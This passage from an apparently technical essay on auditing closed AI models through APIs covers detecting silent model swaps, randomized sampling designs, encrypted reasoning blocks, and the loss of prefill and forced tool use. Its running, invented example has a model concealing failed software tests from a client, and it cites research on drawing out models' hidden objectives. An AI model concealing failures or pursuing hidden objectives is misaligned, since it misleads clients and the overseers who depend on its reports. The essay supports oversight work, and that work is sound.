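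Later methods slow the model less because they keep the fast routines and control the shape of the batch instead. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad the batch to a constant size while the model writes its answers, which gave 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant routines. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) protects only the requests that need exact repeatability. One version of the method added 0.5% to 0.8% to the response time of ordinary batching. The *BlockLock* tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters on one or two GPUs, so the slowdown for a frontier model is unknown, but a developer might be able to offer exact repeatability for audit requests alone.

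An outside auditor cannot install any of this because it all runs on the developer's servers. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical results only on the same hardware, with the same software and numerical format, so a developer that replaces its GPUs can prevent an exact replay without changing the model.

### When the noise matters

Rounding errors have little effect on a rate. Suppose two tokens are tied and an error lowers the score of one by 0.125. At temperature zero, this decides the outcome completely. At temperature one, the other token's probability becomes

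1 / (1 + e^(−0.125)) ≈ 0.53

instead of 0.50. An error of this size is realistic: Qi and colleagues saw a score move from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs and change the rest of the text.

Yuan and colleagues tested one small reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems, using different combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of its accuracy across twelve combinations was 9.15 percentage points. When they drew 64 random answers to each problem, the standard deviation of average accuracy across six combinations was only 0.37 points. Even that variation may be mostly sampling error, because the standard deviation was higher, at 0.74 points, when they used more precise arithmetic, which nearly eliminates rounding differences.

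An auditor who wants to estimate a rate should therefore sample at a normal temperature, where rounding matters little. Repeated draws at temperature zero are a poor substitute. The eight "New York City" answers in 1,000 reflect conditions on the server, not the probability the model assigned to those words.

Rounding matters far more for an exact replay. Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point when the set-up changed, using the common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. For an agent, a divergence can be a different action. Qi and colleagues took 188 requests that called for a software function and changed only which other requests were processed in the same batch. The model's function call changed in two of the 188. If every call carried that risk independently, at least one call would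 change in about two out of three runs of 100 calls.

An auditor who has kept the text can rewind without an exact replay. The Mythos 5 replays, for example, didn't depend on whether the model would have produced the same 1,400 actions again.

It is harder to prove to a third party that a transcript is genuine. If an auditor publishes an alarming answer and the developer sends the same request and gets a harmless one, nobody can tell whether the auditor's transcript is real. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A number called the seed determines all the random numbers in advance, so a verifier who has the model and the seed can work out which token should have come next at every position. In the paper's experiments, over 98% of the tokens matched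 exactly despite rounding errors. Where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives, so an invented passage should fail this check quickly.

The method also detects when a provider uses a compressed copy of the model. From 300 tokens of output, it gave a copy stored at 4 bits per weight a worse score than a correct copy more than 99.9% of the time. But it requires a trusted copy of the weights, which an outside auditor of a closed model does not have. The developer would have to give the weights to someone both sides trust and let the auditor fix or record the seed.

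### Changes during an audit

Some providers change what they serve without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider, and recorded the log-probabilities of the answer's first token. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. Two providers replied to questions about the changes, and both declined to give details.

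This comes to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 1.6% chance of a change in a given week, but the researchers counted only large shifts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, which is nearly 5% per endpoint per week. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Most of this evidence concerns companies that host other developers' models, so it probably overstates the risk for an auditor who uses a frontier developer's own API.

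The 2026 paper also describes infrastructure bugs at a frontier developer, Anthropic, that degraded answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their worst, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor measuring a rate during those weeks would have sampled from a mixture of the intended model and a faulty one.

Providers can also save money by storing the weights with fewer bits, known as quantization, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. There is less evidence for the common suspicion that developers switch to weaker models at busy hours. The 2025 log-probability study mentions the possibility but found no case of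 it. Benchmark scores would be a poor way to detect such changes, since according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) quantized models score almost the same as the originals.

Other changes are public but easy to miss. The default reasoning effort is "high" on Claude Opus 5 but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. An auditor who compared the two without setting the effort would be changing both the model and the effort setting. Using the same setting for both only partly solves the problem, because Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at any given setting.

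A refusal can also lead to an answer from a different model. When Anthropic's safety classifiers decline a request to Opus 5.5, the response includes a refusal marker and names the policy area. The client can ask the server to retry declined requests automatically on another model. This option is off by default, but ready-made software may turn it on without the auditor knowing. The transcripts would then contain another model's answers to the most sensitive prompts. Auditors should keep the option off and count classifier refusals separately from the model's own.

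*Frontier AI Auditing* treats constant change as an obstacle to auditing in general. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change how they use it, so a conclusion that was correct at the time may mislead within days or weeks. The paper recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. It also recommends continuous automated monitoring of API behavior and configuration. The paper adds that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, and that developers usually grant further access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see. Developers can also strongly influence the timing and scope of an audit and whether its results are published.

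### Tests for a changed model

Gao and colleagues' test works on text alone and can compare one API with itself at two times. The auditor collects several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts in both periods. For any two answers to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the model has not changed, answers from different periods should be as similar to each other as answers from the same period. The test statistic is

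D = S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2·S₁₂

where S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the average similarities within the first and second periods and S₁₂ is the average similarity between them. To find out how large D gets by chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a D at least as large as the real one.

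The test used 25 prompts, with ten answers to each per period, and a 5% false-alarm rate. Its median power, the probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Most swaps between different models were easy to detect, but the test missed about a quarter of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Passing the test is therefore only moderate evidence that nothing changed.

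Log-probabilities make a model change far easier to detect. The 2025 log-probability method compares the average log-probability of each possible first token in the two periods, using ten one-token requests per period. It could detect a model that had received one additional training step. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

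The 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues gets close to this sensitivity from text alone by using near-ties between possible first tokens. At temperature zero, the researchers look for very short prompts whose first output token varies between requests, partly because of the rounding errors described above. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one token then dominates. Five such prompts, sent three times each, were enough for a good detector. However, the auditor has to see the first token the model writes, and the method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It would presumably fail on Opus 5.5 too, because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning or read it in full.

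New hardware or serving software may also trigger all three tests, and none identifies the cause. An auditor can accept this because any systematic change in the answers is a reason not to pool the data.

A provider that diverts only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for the provider's general settings, and counts the answers that remain extreme. When a substitute handled 10% of 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had zero power in the settings used to compare the two methods. *API-TAIL* also had zero power in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

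Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompt the model for random numbers and strings, because each model's supposedly random output has its own biases. Before the audit begins, a small pilot determines how many requests it needs. For pairs of models that were distinguishable in the pilot, the method detected the diversion of 30% of requests from one model to the other with an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The method does not test for changes in reasoning effort.

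These two methods suit an auditor who suspects a reseller. *API-TAIL* requires the weights of the advertised model, and Zhang and colleagues' method requires an endpoint that the auditor can trust to serve that model. If a closed model is available only from its developer, the auditor can compare its answers only with earlier ones. If the developer sends 10% of requests to another model throughout the audit, no comparison over time will reveal it, because the mixture is the same in every period.

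### Mixing the branches in time

Since the tests miss some changes, auditors also need a design that keeps the comparison valid when a change goes unnoticed. Suppose the auditor of the 40 software tests wants to know whether the model leaves out failures more often when writing for the client than for the lead engineer. The auditor draws 200 summaries for the engineer in the morning and 200 for the client in the afternoon. The intended reader makes no difference, but at noon the developer changes a setting that raises the share of summaries leaving out the failures from 10% to 20%.

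| Design | Summaries | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One branch at a time | For the engineer | 20 of 200 | none | 10% |
| One branch at a time | For the client | none | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Mixed | For the engineer | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 15% |
| Mixed | For the client | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 15% |

When the auditor samples one branch at a time, the branches differ by ten percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5. A conventional test gives a p-value of about 0.005, and the auditor reports that the model hides failures from clients. In the mixed design, the same change affects both branches equally, so the false effect disappears. The change is visible in the mixed data as a difference between morning and afternoon within each branch. The counts in the table are expected values, and real counts would vary around them.

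In practice, an auditor could take the following steps:

1. Record the exact model identifier, the time and every setting with each request, including settings left at their defaults. Save the complete response, with any refusal marker.
2. Mix the branches in random order. One way is to work in blocks of twenty requests, ten from each branch, and shuffle each block. Strict alternation is less safe, because a service that alternated between two machines would give each branch its own machine.
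3. Repeat a fixed set of control prompts from the first hour to the last. They should resemble the audit's other prompts, since a provider could recognise obvious monitoring requests and answer those consistently.
4. Compare the control answers from different periods with a two-sample test such as Gao and colleagues'. If the test finds a change, analyze the data before and after it separately.

The auditor should decide beforehand how many tests to run. Twenty tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time on an unchanged model. For their hourly monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only when the statistic was at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average.

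Control prompts cannot replace random order. If the auditor in the example had kept the branches separate and added 50 control summaries in each half of the day, the rise from 10% to 20% would have been statistically significant only about 30% of the time. Random order protects the comparison even if no one notices the change. But the combined rate of 15% still wouldn't be meaningful, because neither version of the model leaves out failures at that rate. And if the change had altered how the model responds to clients in particular, the difference between the branches would be an average of two different effects.

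Random order also fails if the service chooses a model according to the content of the prompt, which the 2025 log-probability study lists as another possibility. If requests that mention a client went to one model and requests that mention an engineer went to another, the difference between the branches would be repeatable, but it would come from the routing. The control prompts would show nothing unusual, because each would go to the same model every time. To rule this out, an auditor needs the developer's record of which model and configuration produced each answer.

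## Returning to an earlier turn when the reasoning is hidden

Once the auditor has good evidence that the model is not changing, they can go back to an earlier turn and continue from there. For a model that answers without reasoning first, the visible messages are the whole prefix, so anyone who saved them can rebuild any point in the conversation. Most frontier models now reason before they answer, and the newest ones also take their reasoning from earlier turns as input. This earlier reasoning is part of the prefix, but the auditor never sees it in full. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both limited how a user may send it back.

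### How a reasoning block travels

A reasoning block is an encrypted package of hidden reasoning that comes back with an answer. (Anthropic calls it a thinking block and OpenAI calls it a reasoning item.) Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, describes the round trip. The API returns the model's answer together with the encrypted reasoning. The client saves both and sends both back, unaltered, with the next question. Anthropic's server then decrypts the block and puts the reasoning back in its place, so the model reads more than the auditor does. With Q for a question, R for reasoning and A for an answer:

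```
The auditor reads:   Q1       A1   Q2       A2   Q3       A3
The model reads:     Q1  R1   A1   Q2  R2   A2   Q3  R3   A3
```

The auditor can ask for a readable summary of the hidden reasoning, but the model under test never receives it. Without a summary, the readable part of the reasoning block is empty, and the server ignores anything the auditor types there.

With older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, an auditor loses nothing by editing the second turn of a finished conversation, because the model would not have read its reasoning from that turn again anyway. The API strips out Haiku 4.5's reasoning once the turn is over. OpenAI describes the same default for its models before GPT-5.6, the family that introduced persisted reasoning on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

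### The rules introduced in 2026

On Anthropic's newest models, when a client sends a reasoning block back, the API checks whether the system instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* calls this the prefix check. If anything has changed, every block after the change fails. The API then rejects the request with an error, unless the user has chosen to drop the failing blocks and have the model answer without them.

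Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. Claude Opus 5.5 can read the reasoning of Claude Opus 5, but not that of any Fable or Mythos model. On four models, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a block fails either of these tests, the API leaves it out and processes the request without returning an error.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule with GPT-6.2, released on 17 November (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). The API always accepts the request but removes any reasoning that follows an edit. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that this can make answers worse and lead the model to use extra tokens repeating earlier work.

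The table combines OpenAI's rules, the dates in Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the account rules in Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the guide.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts that lose reasoning after an earlier edit | Can an unrelated account use the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Opened on or after 31 August | Yes |
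| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Opened on or after 31 August | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Opened on or after 31 August | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Opened on or after 31 August | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | All | No |

An auditor's options on four of these models depend on when they opened their account. On an older account, a mismatched block still reaches the model unchanged unless the user asks for the stricter treatment. A university laboratory with an old account and an audit firm with a new one could make the same edit to the same conversation with Opus 5.5 and get different results, because the model would receive the reasoning only in the laboratory's case. Neither would see an error if the firm had chosen to drop failing blocks.

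Using a gateway adds another uncertainty. OpenRouter warns that enforcement of the check for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request, and that providers not yet enforcing it may start at any time.

Google and xAI have used similar packages. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 returned encrypted "thought signatures" and rejected some tool-using requests that left them out, while xAI's API could return Grok 4's reasoning in encrypted form. Neither practice would by itself prevent an auditor from editing an earlier turn, because an API can require a client to return a package without checking everything before it.

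### One interrogation, operation by operation

The audit of the 40 software tests, 3 of which failed, could run to five turns:

1. The auditor supplies the log and asks for a summary for the client. The model answers that all tests passed.
2. The auditor writes that the client signs the contract tomorrow and asks for a single line. The model answers "All 40 tests passed."
3. The auditor asks whether the model read the whole log, and it answers yes.
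4. The auditor asks which test ran longest, and it names test 31.
5. The auditor asks how many tests failed, and it answers none.

The auditor now wants to know whether the remark about the contract matters. One way to test this is to change the remark to "the client signed the contract last week", keep everything else the same, and ask a sixth question about whether the model would correct anything in the summary.

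| Operation | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut back to the end of turn two and draw the third answer again | Possible, with reasoning intact | Possible, with reasoning intact |
| Cut back to the end of turn two and ask a new question | Possible, with reasoning intact | Possible, with reasoning intact |
| Edit the remark in turn two, keep turns three to five | Request refused, or reasoning from turns two to five dropped | Reasoning from turns two to five dropped |
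| Delete turn two entirely, keep turns three to five | Request refused, or reasoning from turns three to five dropped | Reasoning from turns three to five kept |
| Give the transcript to an auditor at another organisation | Runs without the reasoning | Runs without the reasoning |
| Resample from the middle of the reasoning in turn three | Not possible | Not possible |

On GPT-6.2, reasoning from earlier turns matters only if the model is set to read it. Each response includes a field showing which setting was in effect, and the auditor should save it.

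In nearly every row, a block survives if all the changes come after it. Petri's rollback therefore still works, because it only cuts a conversation back and continues from there. The UK institute's method of restarting an agent from an edited summary also still works. OpenRouter notes that a new conversation with only a summary and one new message never fails the check, because the client sends no old reasoning.

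### Two differences instead of one

With the edit in the third row, the auditor can no longer guarantee that only one thing changes at a time. The edited branch replaces the old remark with a new one, and it also lacks the reasoning from four turns, all of which is present in the original branch. If the rates differ, either change could be the cause.

Suppose the auditor draws 400 answers to the sixth question in each branch and counts how many still conceal the failures. The figures here are invented:

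| Remark in turn two | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Client signs tomorrow | 30% | 18% |
| Client signed last week | Not available | 12% |

The rate falls by 18 percentage points between the two branches, from 30% to 12%. Dropping the reasoning without changing the contract remark accounts for 12 of those points, and the remark accounts for the other 6. An auditor who compared the two branches directly would attribute all 18 points to the remark.

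Dropping the reasoning in the control branch too partly fixes the problem. The comparison is then between 18% and 12%, a difference of 6 points with a standard error of about 2.5. The effect is probably real, but only a third of the size that the uncorrected comparison suggested.

In an ordinary conversation, the auditor can return to an earlier turn by leaving out the reasoning blocks. Anthropic lets a client omit reasoning from earlier turns as long as it does not remove a block between two that it keeps. Some OpenAI models have a setting that limits them to reasoning from the current turn.

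Returning to an earlier turn is harder with an agent, because Anthropic counts a whole chain of tool calls as a single turn, however long, and requires the client to send back all the reasoning within it. An auditor could instead make a sham edit in the control branch, rewording the message that was edited in the other branch without changing its meaning, and choose to have failing blocks dropped. The API should then drop the same blocks in both branches. The sham edit serves the same purpose as the neutral opening in Anthropic's replays. Both companies can report which blocks the API dropped, and the auditor should check that the lists for the two branches match.

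The matched comparison measures only how much the remark matters when the model has its old answers in context but not the reasoning behind them, which is narrower than what the auditor set out to learn. Suppose the model's reasoning in turn two included a plan to keep quiet about the failures until the client had signed, and the remark affects later answers only through that plan. The auditor would find no effect, because the plan is missing from both branches. A difference between matched branches is therefore good evidence that the remark can influence the answer, but finding no difference is weak evidence that the remark has no influence in normal use.

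Filling the empty cell would not settle everything either. An auditor with an older account can do so on Opus 5.5, but the model would then receive a conversation in which the client signed last week, together with its own reasoning about a client who signs tomorrow. Because the reasoning is encrypted, the auditor could not check whether it mentions the date or correct it if it does.

For many purposes, the auditor should instead cut back to the end of turn one and have the model regenerate everything after it. One set of branches gets the old remark and the other the new one, and the auditor repeats the later questions in both. All the reasoning is then intact and consistent with the conversation. This measures the total effect of the remark, including any effect through the model's intermediate answers.

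However, producing everything again costs more. With 400 draws per branch and five new answers per draw, the auditor pays for 4,000 answers instead of 800. The branches also diverge. In some of them the model will disclose the failures in turn two, which changes what it means to ask whether it would correct the summary. For an agent that has taken 1,400 actions, producing everything again may not be feasible.

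### Edits that leave the reasoning intact

Some experiments avoid the problem because they change only what comes after the last reasoning block. An agent that has just received a command's output has not yet reasoned about it, so an auditor can alter that output and resample the next action without invalidating any reasoning. Many of Anthropic's Mythos 5 replays changed the evidence shortly before the point where the transcript was cut. An outsider could run a version of that experiment on their own recording, as long as they change only the latest output.

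New instructions can also go at the end of the conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how to append a system instruction at the point where it should start to apply, without changing earlier messages. A weakness of this design is that an instruction's effect can depend on its position. The scope reminder in Anthropic's replays worked best when it came last.

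On 1 September, Anthropic released a beta feature that lets a client mark a system message so that the model sees it for one turn only. The message stays in the saved list, so later reasoning blocks remain valid. An auditor could use this feature to test whether a warning still has an effect after the model stops seeing it. The auditor has to plan this before the run, since inserting such a message into an old recording would count as an edit.

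Starting with GPT-6.2, the API also places the text of its separate "instructions" field after the conversation instead of before it. This should make the field convenient for controlled changes, because no earlier reasoning comes after it. But identical requests to GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol now produce different prefixes, so an auditor comparing the two might mistake an effect of the new position for a difference between the models.

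OpenAI's exception for deletions is useful to auditors because, on GPT-6.2, deleting a whole message does not by itself cause the API to remove the reasoning that follows. An auditor who expects to vary a remark can put it in its own message from the start, then delete that message in one branch. Both branches keep the later reasoning. However, the model wrote that reasoning after reading the remark. If deleting the remark makes no difference, the reasoning may still carry the remark's influence, as it did with the hint that Macar and colleagues removed.

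Finally, an auditor can switch the reasoning off if the model allows it. The visible messages are then the entire prefix, and every edit in the table becomes possible. Claude Sonnet 5 allows this, as do Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at all but the highest effort settings. Sonnet 5.5 has a setting with the same effect in conversations without tools. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 always reason. With reasoning off, the audit tests a version of the model that may behave differently from the one most people use. For example, Anthropic notes that Opus 5 occasionally writes tool calls as plain text when its reasoning is off.

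### Handing the transcript to someone else

A second auditor needs the same starting point to check a finding. The visible messages are easy to hand over, but on Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the API drops any reasoning block that an unrelated account produced. GPT-6.2 also loses its reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation. In both cases the second auditor's requests still succeed, so there is no obvious sign that the starting point has changed.

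In the invented audit, the first auditor reports that the model conceals the failures 30% of the time. The second replays the published transcript and gets 18%. With 400 draws each, the gap is much too large to be explained by sampling error, and the developer could fairly say that the finding did not replicate, even though both auditors measured correctly. The first auditor should therefore publish two rates, one with the reasoning and one without, because anyone with the transcript and access to the model can check the rate without the reasoning.

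The first auditor can also run new requests on the second auditor's behalf, though this makes the check less independent. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, which helps colleagues but not auditors at separate institutions. On GPT-6.2, even colleagues can lose the reasoning. Clients can attach an end-user identifier to each request, and the API removes the reasoning if the identifier changes between two requests or if only one of them has an identifier. A team can avoid this by agreeing on one identifier for the audit or using none.

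Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 still accept reasoning from unrelated accounts, but Anthropic may leave out a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing. This matters to safety auditors because they send many requests that look like misuse. If Anthropic suspended an auditor's account over those requests, other people replaying the auditor's transcripts could lose the reasoning too.

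The restrictions on models also interfere with comparisons. Both investigations of Mythos 5 replaced it with other models partway through a recorded run. An outsider can do this too, but the replacement model often cannot read the original's reasoning. Opus 5.5 would see the reasoning when continuing an Opus 5 recording, but Opus 5 would not see it when continuing an Opus 5.5 recording. To compare them in both directions without favouring either, the auditor would have to remove the reasoning from both models' recordings.

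### Resampling inside the reasoning

An outside auditor of these models cannot currently return to the middle of a passage of hidden reasoning. The reasoning arrives as a single encrypted block, so the auditor cannot cut it at a chosen sentence or add a new one. The auditor can only go back to the question and have the model reason again from the beginning.

This still gives a correct overall rate. If *r* stands for a complete passage of reasoning, the probability of a deceptive answer is

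P(deceptive) = Σ P(r) × P(deceptive | r)

summed over all the passages the model might write. Drawing whole answers estimates the left side. It reveals nothing about how the two factors on the right combine. A rate of 30% could come from a model that settles on deception in its first sentence in three runs out of ten and then always follows through. It could equally come from a model that stays undecided in every run until the last line. In the first model, a monitor that reads the reasoning could give an early warning. In the second, there would be almost nothing to notice until the end.

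Researchers can tell these cases apart when they have the weights. Merrill and Srivastava do this directly by resampling sentence by sentence, and Macar and colleagues insert sentences to test what a particular thought contributes. Both methods require reading the reasoning, cutting it and continuing from the cut.

One of the models Merrill and Srivastava tested belongs to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the raw reasoning is available for analysis and safety research, but advises against showing it to end users. An auditor can therefore practise these methods on an OpenAI model, but the results are a poor guide to GPT-6.2. Even between two of the models in that experiment, the share of deceptive runs with a single decisive sentence differed more than threefold.

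With agents, an auditor can still resample at a coarser level, between actions. A model working on a long task reasons in separate blocks between its tool calls, so the auditor can cut the run between any two actions and keep all the earlier reasoning in place. For a run of 40 actions, 50 continuations from each cut would take 2,000 draws. The results could show that the model committed to a course of action between the twelfth and thirteenth actions, but not which thought led it to commit. This method does not help when the model reasons once, at length, and then answers.

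### Protection against copying

Anthropic and OpenAI both present these rules as safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A strong model's reasoning is unusually good training material for a rival. Anthropic describes unauthorised, industrial-scale campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and reports that they commonly alter the earlier turns of a conversation. Its concern is about safety as well as commerce, because a copied model can acquire abilities useful for cyberattacks or weapons development without the original developer's safeguards.

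Tying blocks to accounts is also meant to protect private information that hidden reasoning may contain, since a person who shares a transcript cannot inspect the encrypted part first. Without the restriction, an auditor who published complete transcripts could be publishing material they had never been able to read.

Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier turns has legitimate uses, and the option to drop failing blocks keeps many of them possible. A programmer who shortens a long conversation this way gets a somewhat slower and more expensive answer. An auditor loses more, because the missing reasoning is part of what the experiment is supposed to hold constant. Several of the newest Claude models also have classifiers that may refuse a request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer. An auditor who asks "What were you thinking when you wrote that?", among the most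 natural questions in an interrogation, therefore risks a refusal that has nothing to do with what the model is hiding.

Anthropic gives no figures for how much copying the prefix check prevents, so it is hard to judge whether the protection justifies the limits it places on audits. The threat is plausible, and a developer cannot easily distinguish auditors from copiers by the number of requests alone. An audit might need a few thousand samples from a handful of conversations, far fewer than an industrial copying campaign, but a campaign spread over thousands of accounts can make equally few requests from each one. Anthropic first enforced the check only on new accounts, where it saw the most abuse. This spared established research groups until the exemption ended with Fable 5.2, but it did not help new groups. Any exemption for auditors would probably have to depend on who they are, rather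 than on how old their accounts are or how much they use them.

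## Starting the model's answer for it

After returning to the right turn, an auditor may want to choose how the model's next answer begins. Suppose that in the audit of the 40 software tests, some summaries open with "Three tests failed, but". The rest of the summary could list the failures or dismiss them. If one summary in 50 opens this way, an auditor who wants to read 100 such continuations has to draw about 5,000 summaries. With a prefill, the auditor writes the opening and the model continues from it, so 100 draws are enough.

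### What a prefill measures

Let *o* stand for the opening and *b* for the behavior of interest, in this case playing down the failures. The overall rate of the behavior is

P(b) = P(o) × P(b | o) + P(not o) × P(b | not o)

A prefill can be used to estimate P(b | o), the rate of b among answers that begin with the opening o, but not P(o), how often the model would begin that way by itself.

If a model answers without reasoning first, the probabilities of its next tokens are the same whether the model generated the opening or the auditor typed it, provided the software splits the opening into the same tokens. An auditor without prefill can therefore get the same estimate by sampling ordinary answers and keeping those that start with the chosen opening. This is practical if one answer in 50 starts that way, but if only one in 10,000 does, collecting 100 continuations would take about a million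 answers.

### Prefills, invented turns and instructions

People often confuse a prefill with two other techniques. In the first, the auditor invents a complete earlier assistant turn and puts a new question after it. The model then starts a new answer instead of continuing an unfinished one, and it can contradict the invented turn. In the second, the auditor tells the model to begin its answer with certain words.

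Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, compared prefills with invented turns. They gave models long tasks and a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more, and told them to keep it confidential. They then questioned the models and counted how many details of the objective they disclosed. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details under plain questioning and up to 71% when the researchers had written an admission into an earlier turn. When they started its answer with words such as "My secret objective is", it disclosed 100% on every task. GPT-4.1 disclosed nothing, with or without the invented admission, and they could not try a prefill on it because OpenAI's API did not support one.

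Instructing the model to open its answer with certain words is a weaker substitute for starting the answer with them directly, because the request becomes part of the prompt and can affect what follows. The auditor wants to know how the model would continue from that opening in an ordinary summary, but the model may treat the requested words as a quotation, or finish the sentence with "that is only what you asked me to write". A model that reasons first can plan around the required words before it writes them. The model can also refuse, and if it refuses more often in the cases where it would have concealed something, the remaining answers are a biased sample.

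Programmers lose much less by switching to instructions. *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, by ProAndMax, describes a small program that intercepts a prefill and turns it into a system instruction to start with the given text. That may be enough for someone who only wanted the answer in a particular data format. For answers that broke off partway, Anthropic suggests quoting the last words in a user message and asking the model to continue. An auditor could present an invented fragment in the same way, but the model would then receive it as a user's claim about its earlier output, which it might not treat as true.

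An auditor who has to use a substitute for prefilling can first compare it with a real prefill on a model that accepts both. This gives a rough idea of how much the substitute misses, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that the gap varies a good deal between models.

### Which models still accept one

Anthropic used to promote prefill. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a powerful technique. In one example there, the programmer asks for Claude's favourite colour and starts the answer with a preference for green, and the model supplies the reason. In January 2025, the company extended the feature to requests that include tools. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, rejected prefills, and so have Anthropic's later models.

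Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need a prefill. Developers also have a safety reason to withhold prefills, which can help people get past a model's refusals. Neither reason takes much account of auditors, who use prefills to see answers the model would otherwise rarely give.

Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepts prefills. Researchers can also apply to Anthropic for access to some retired models that predate the change, such as Claude Opus 4. So outside auditors can still prefill Claude's answers, but only on models well behind the current ones.

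The restriction also limits where an auditor can cut a transcript. If the cut comes right after one of the model's own messages, the request ends with an assistant message and the API rejects it. Replay software for models with this restriction therefore has to cut after a user message or a tool result. A request can also end with an assistant message by accident. *Bug*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes sessions with Claude 4.6 models on Google's cloud that failed with the prefill error after several normal turns. The user suspected that the coding tool had left an assistant message at the end of the message list.

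OpenAI's position is older and has attracted less attention. Its API accepts previous assistant answers in the input, according to the reference page *Cancel a response*, but users report that it will not continue an unfinished one. In the forum thread *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a programmer ended a request to GPT-4o with an assistant message containing a single character, but the model began its answer from the start. Another programmer, in *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, added a user message that said "Continue", and the model sometimes wrote the whole answer again.

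An auditor could miss the problem in the GPT-4o case, because the API accepted the request even though the prefill did nothing. A simple check is to end the prefill in the middle of a word. If it ends with "Three tests fai", a real continuation will normally begin with "led". This is a poor prefill for the audit itself, because the broken word may split into tokens that the model seldom sees. Auditors should run the check on Google's Gemini models and on every commercial host they plan to use for an open-weight model, because hosts can handle the same request differently. Auditors who run the weights on their own machines can prefill any message.

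### Forced tool use and the reasoning setting

Anthropic's newest models also no longer support forced tool use, a setting that makes the model respond by calling a tool. An auditor could use this setting to stop a model from evading a question. For example, the auditor could define a tool for reporting test results whose only field is the number of failures. If required to call it, the model would have to give a number.

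Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all released in September 2026, return an error if a request forces a tool call. Anthropic recommends explaining in the prompt when to use the tool instead. A strict mode ensures any call has the right form, but the model can still answer in prose.

Structured outputs, a feature that restricts the answer to a format the client defines, recover more of what the auditor has lost. A format with one numeric field still forces the model to give a number. In principle, an auditor could imitate a prefill by defining a first field that permits only the value "Three tests failed, but" and a second field for free text. The model would then be filling in a form instead of writing a summary, and the auditor would need to check on an older model whether that changes the result.

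Hidden reasoning makes the problem harder. Users cannot switch it off on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. These models may answer an easy question directly, but the model decides that, so hidden text can come before any visible answer. Even if Anthropic allowed prefills again on these models, someone would have to decide where the opening goes:

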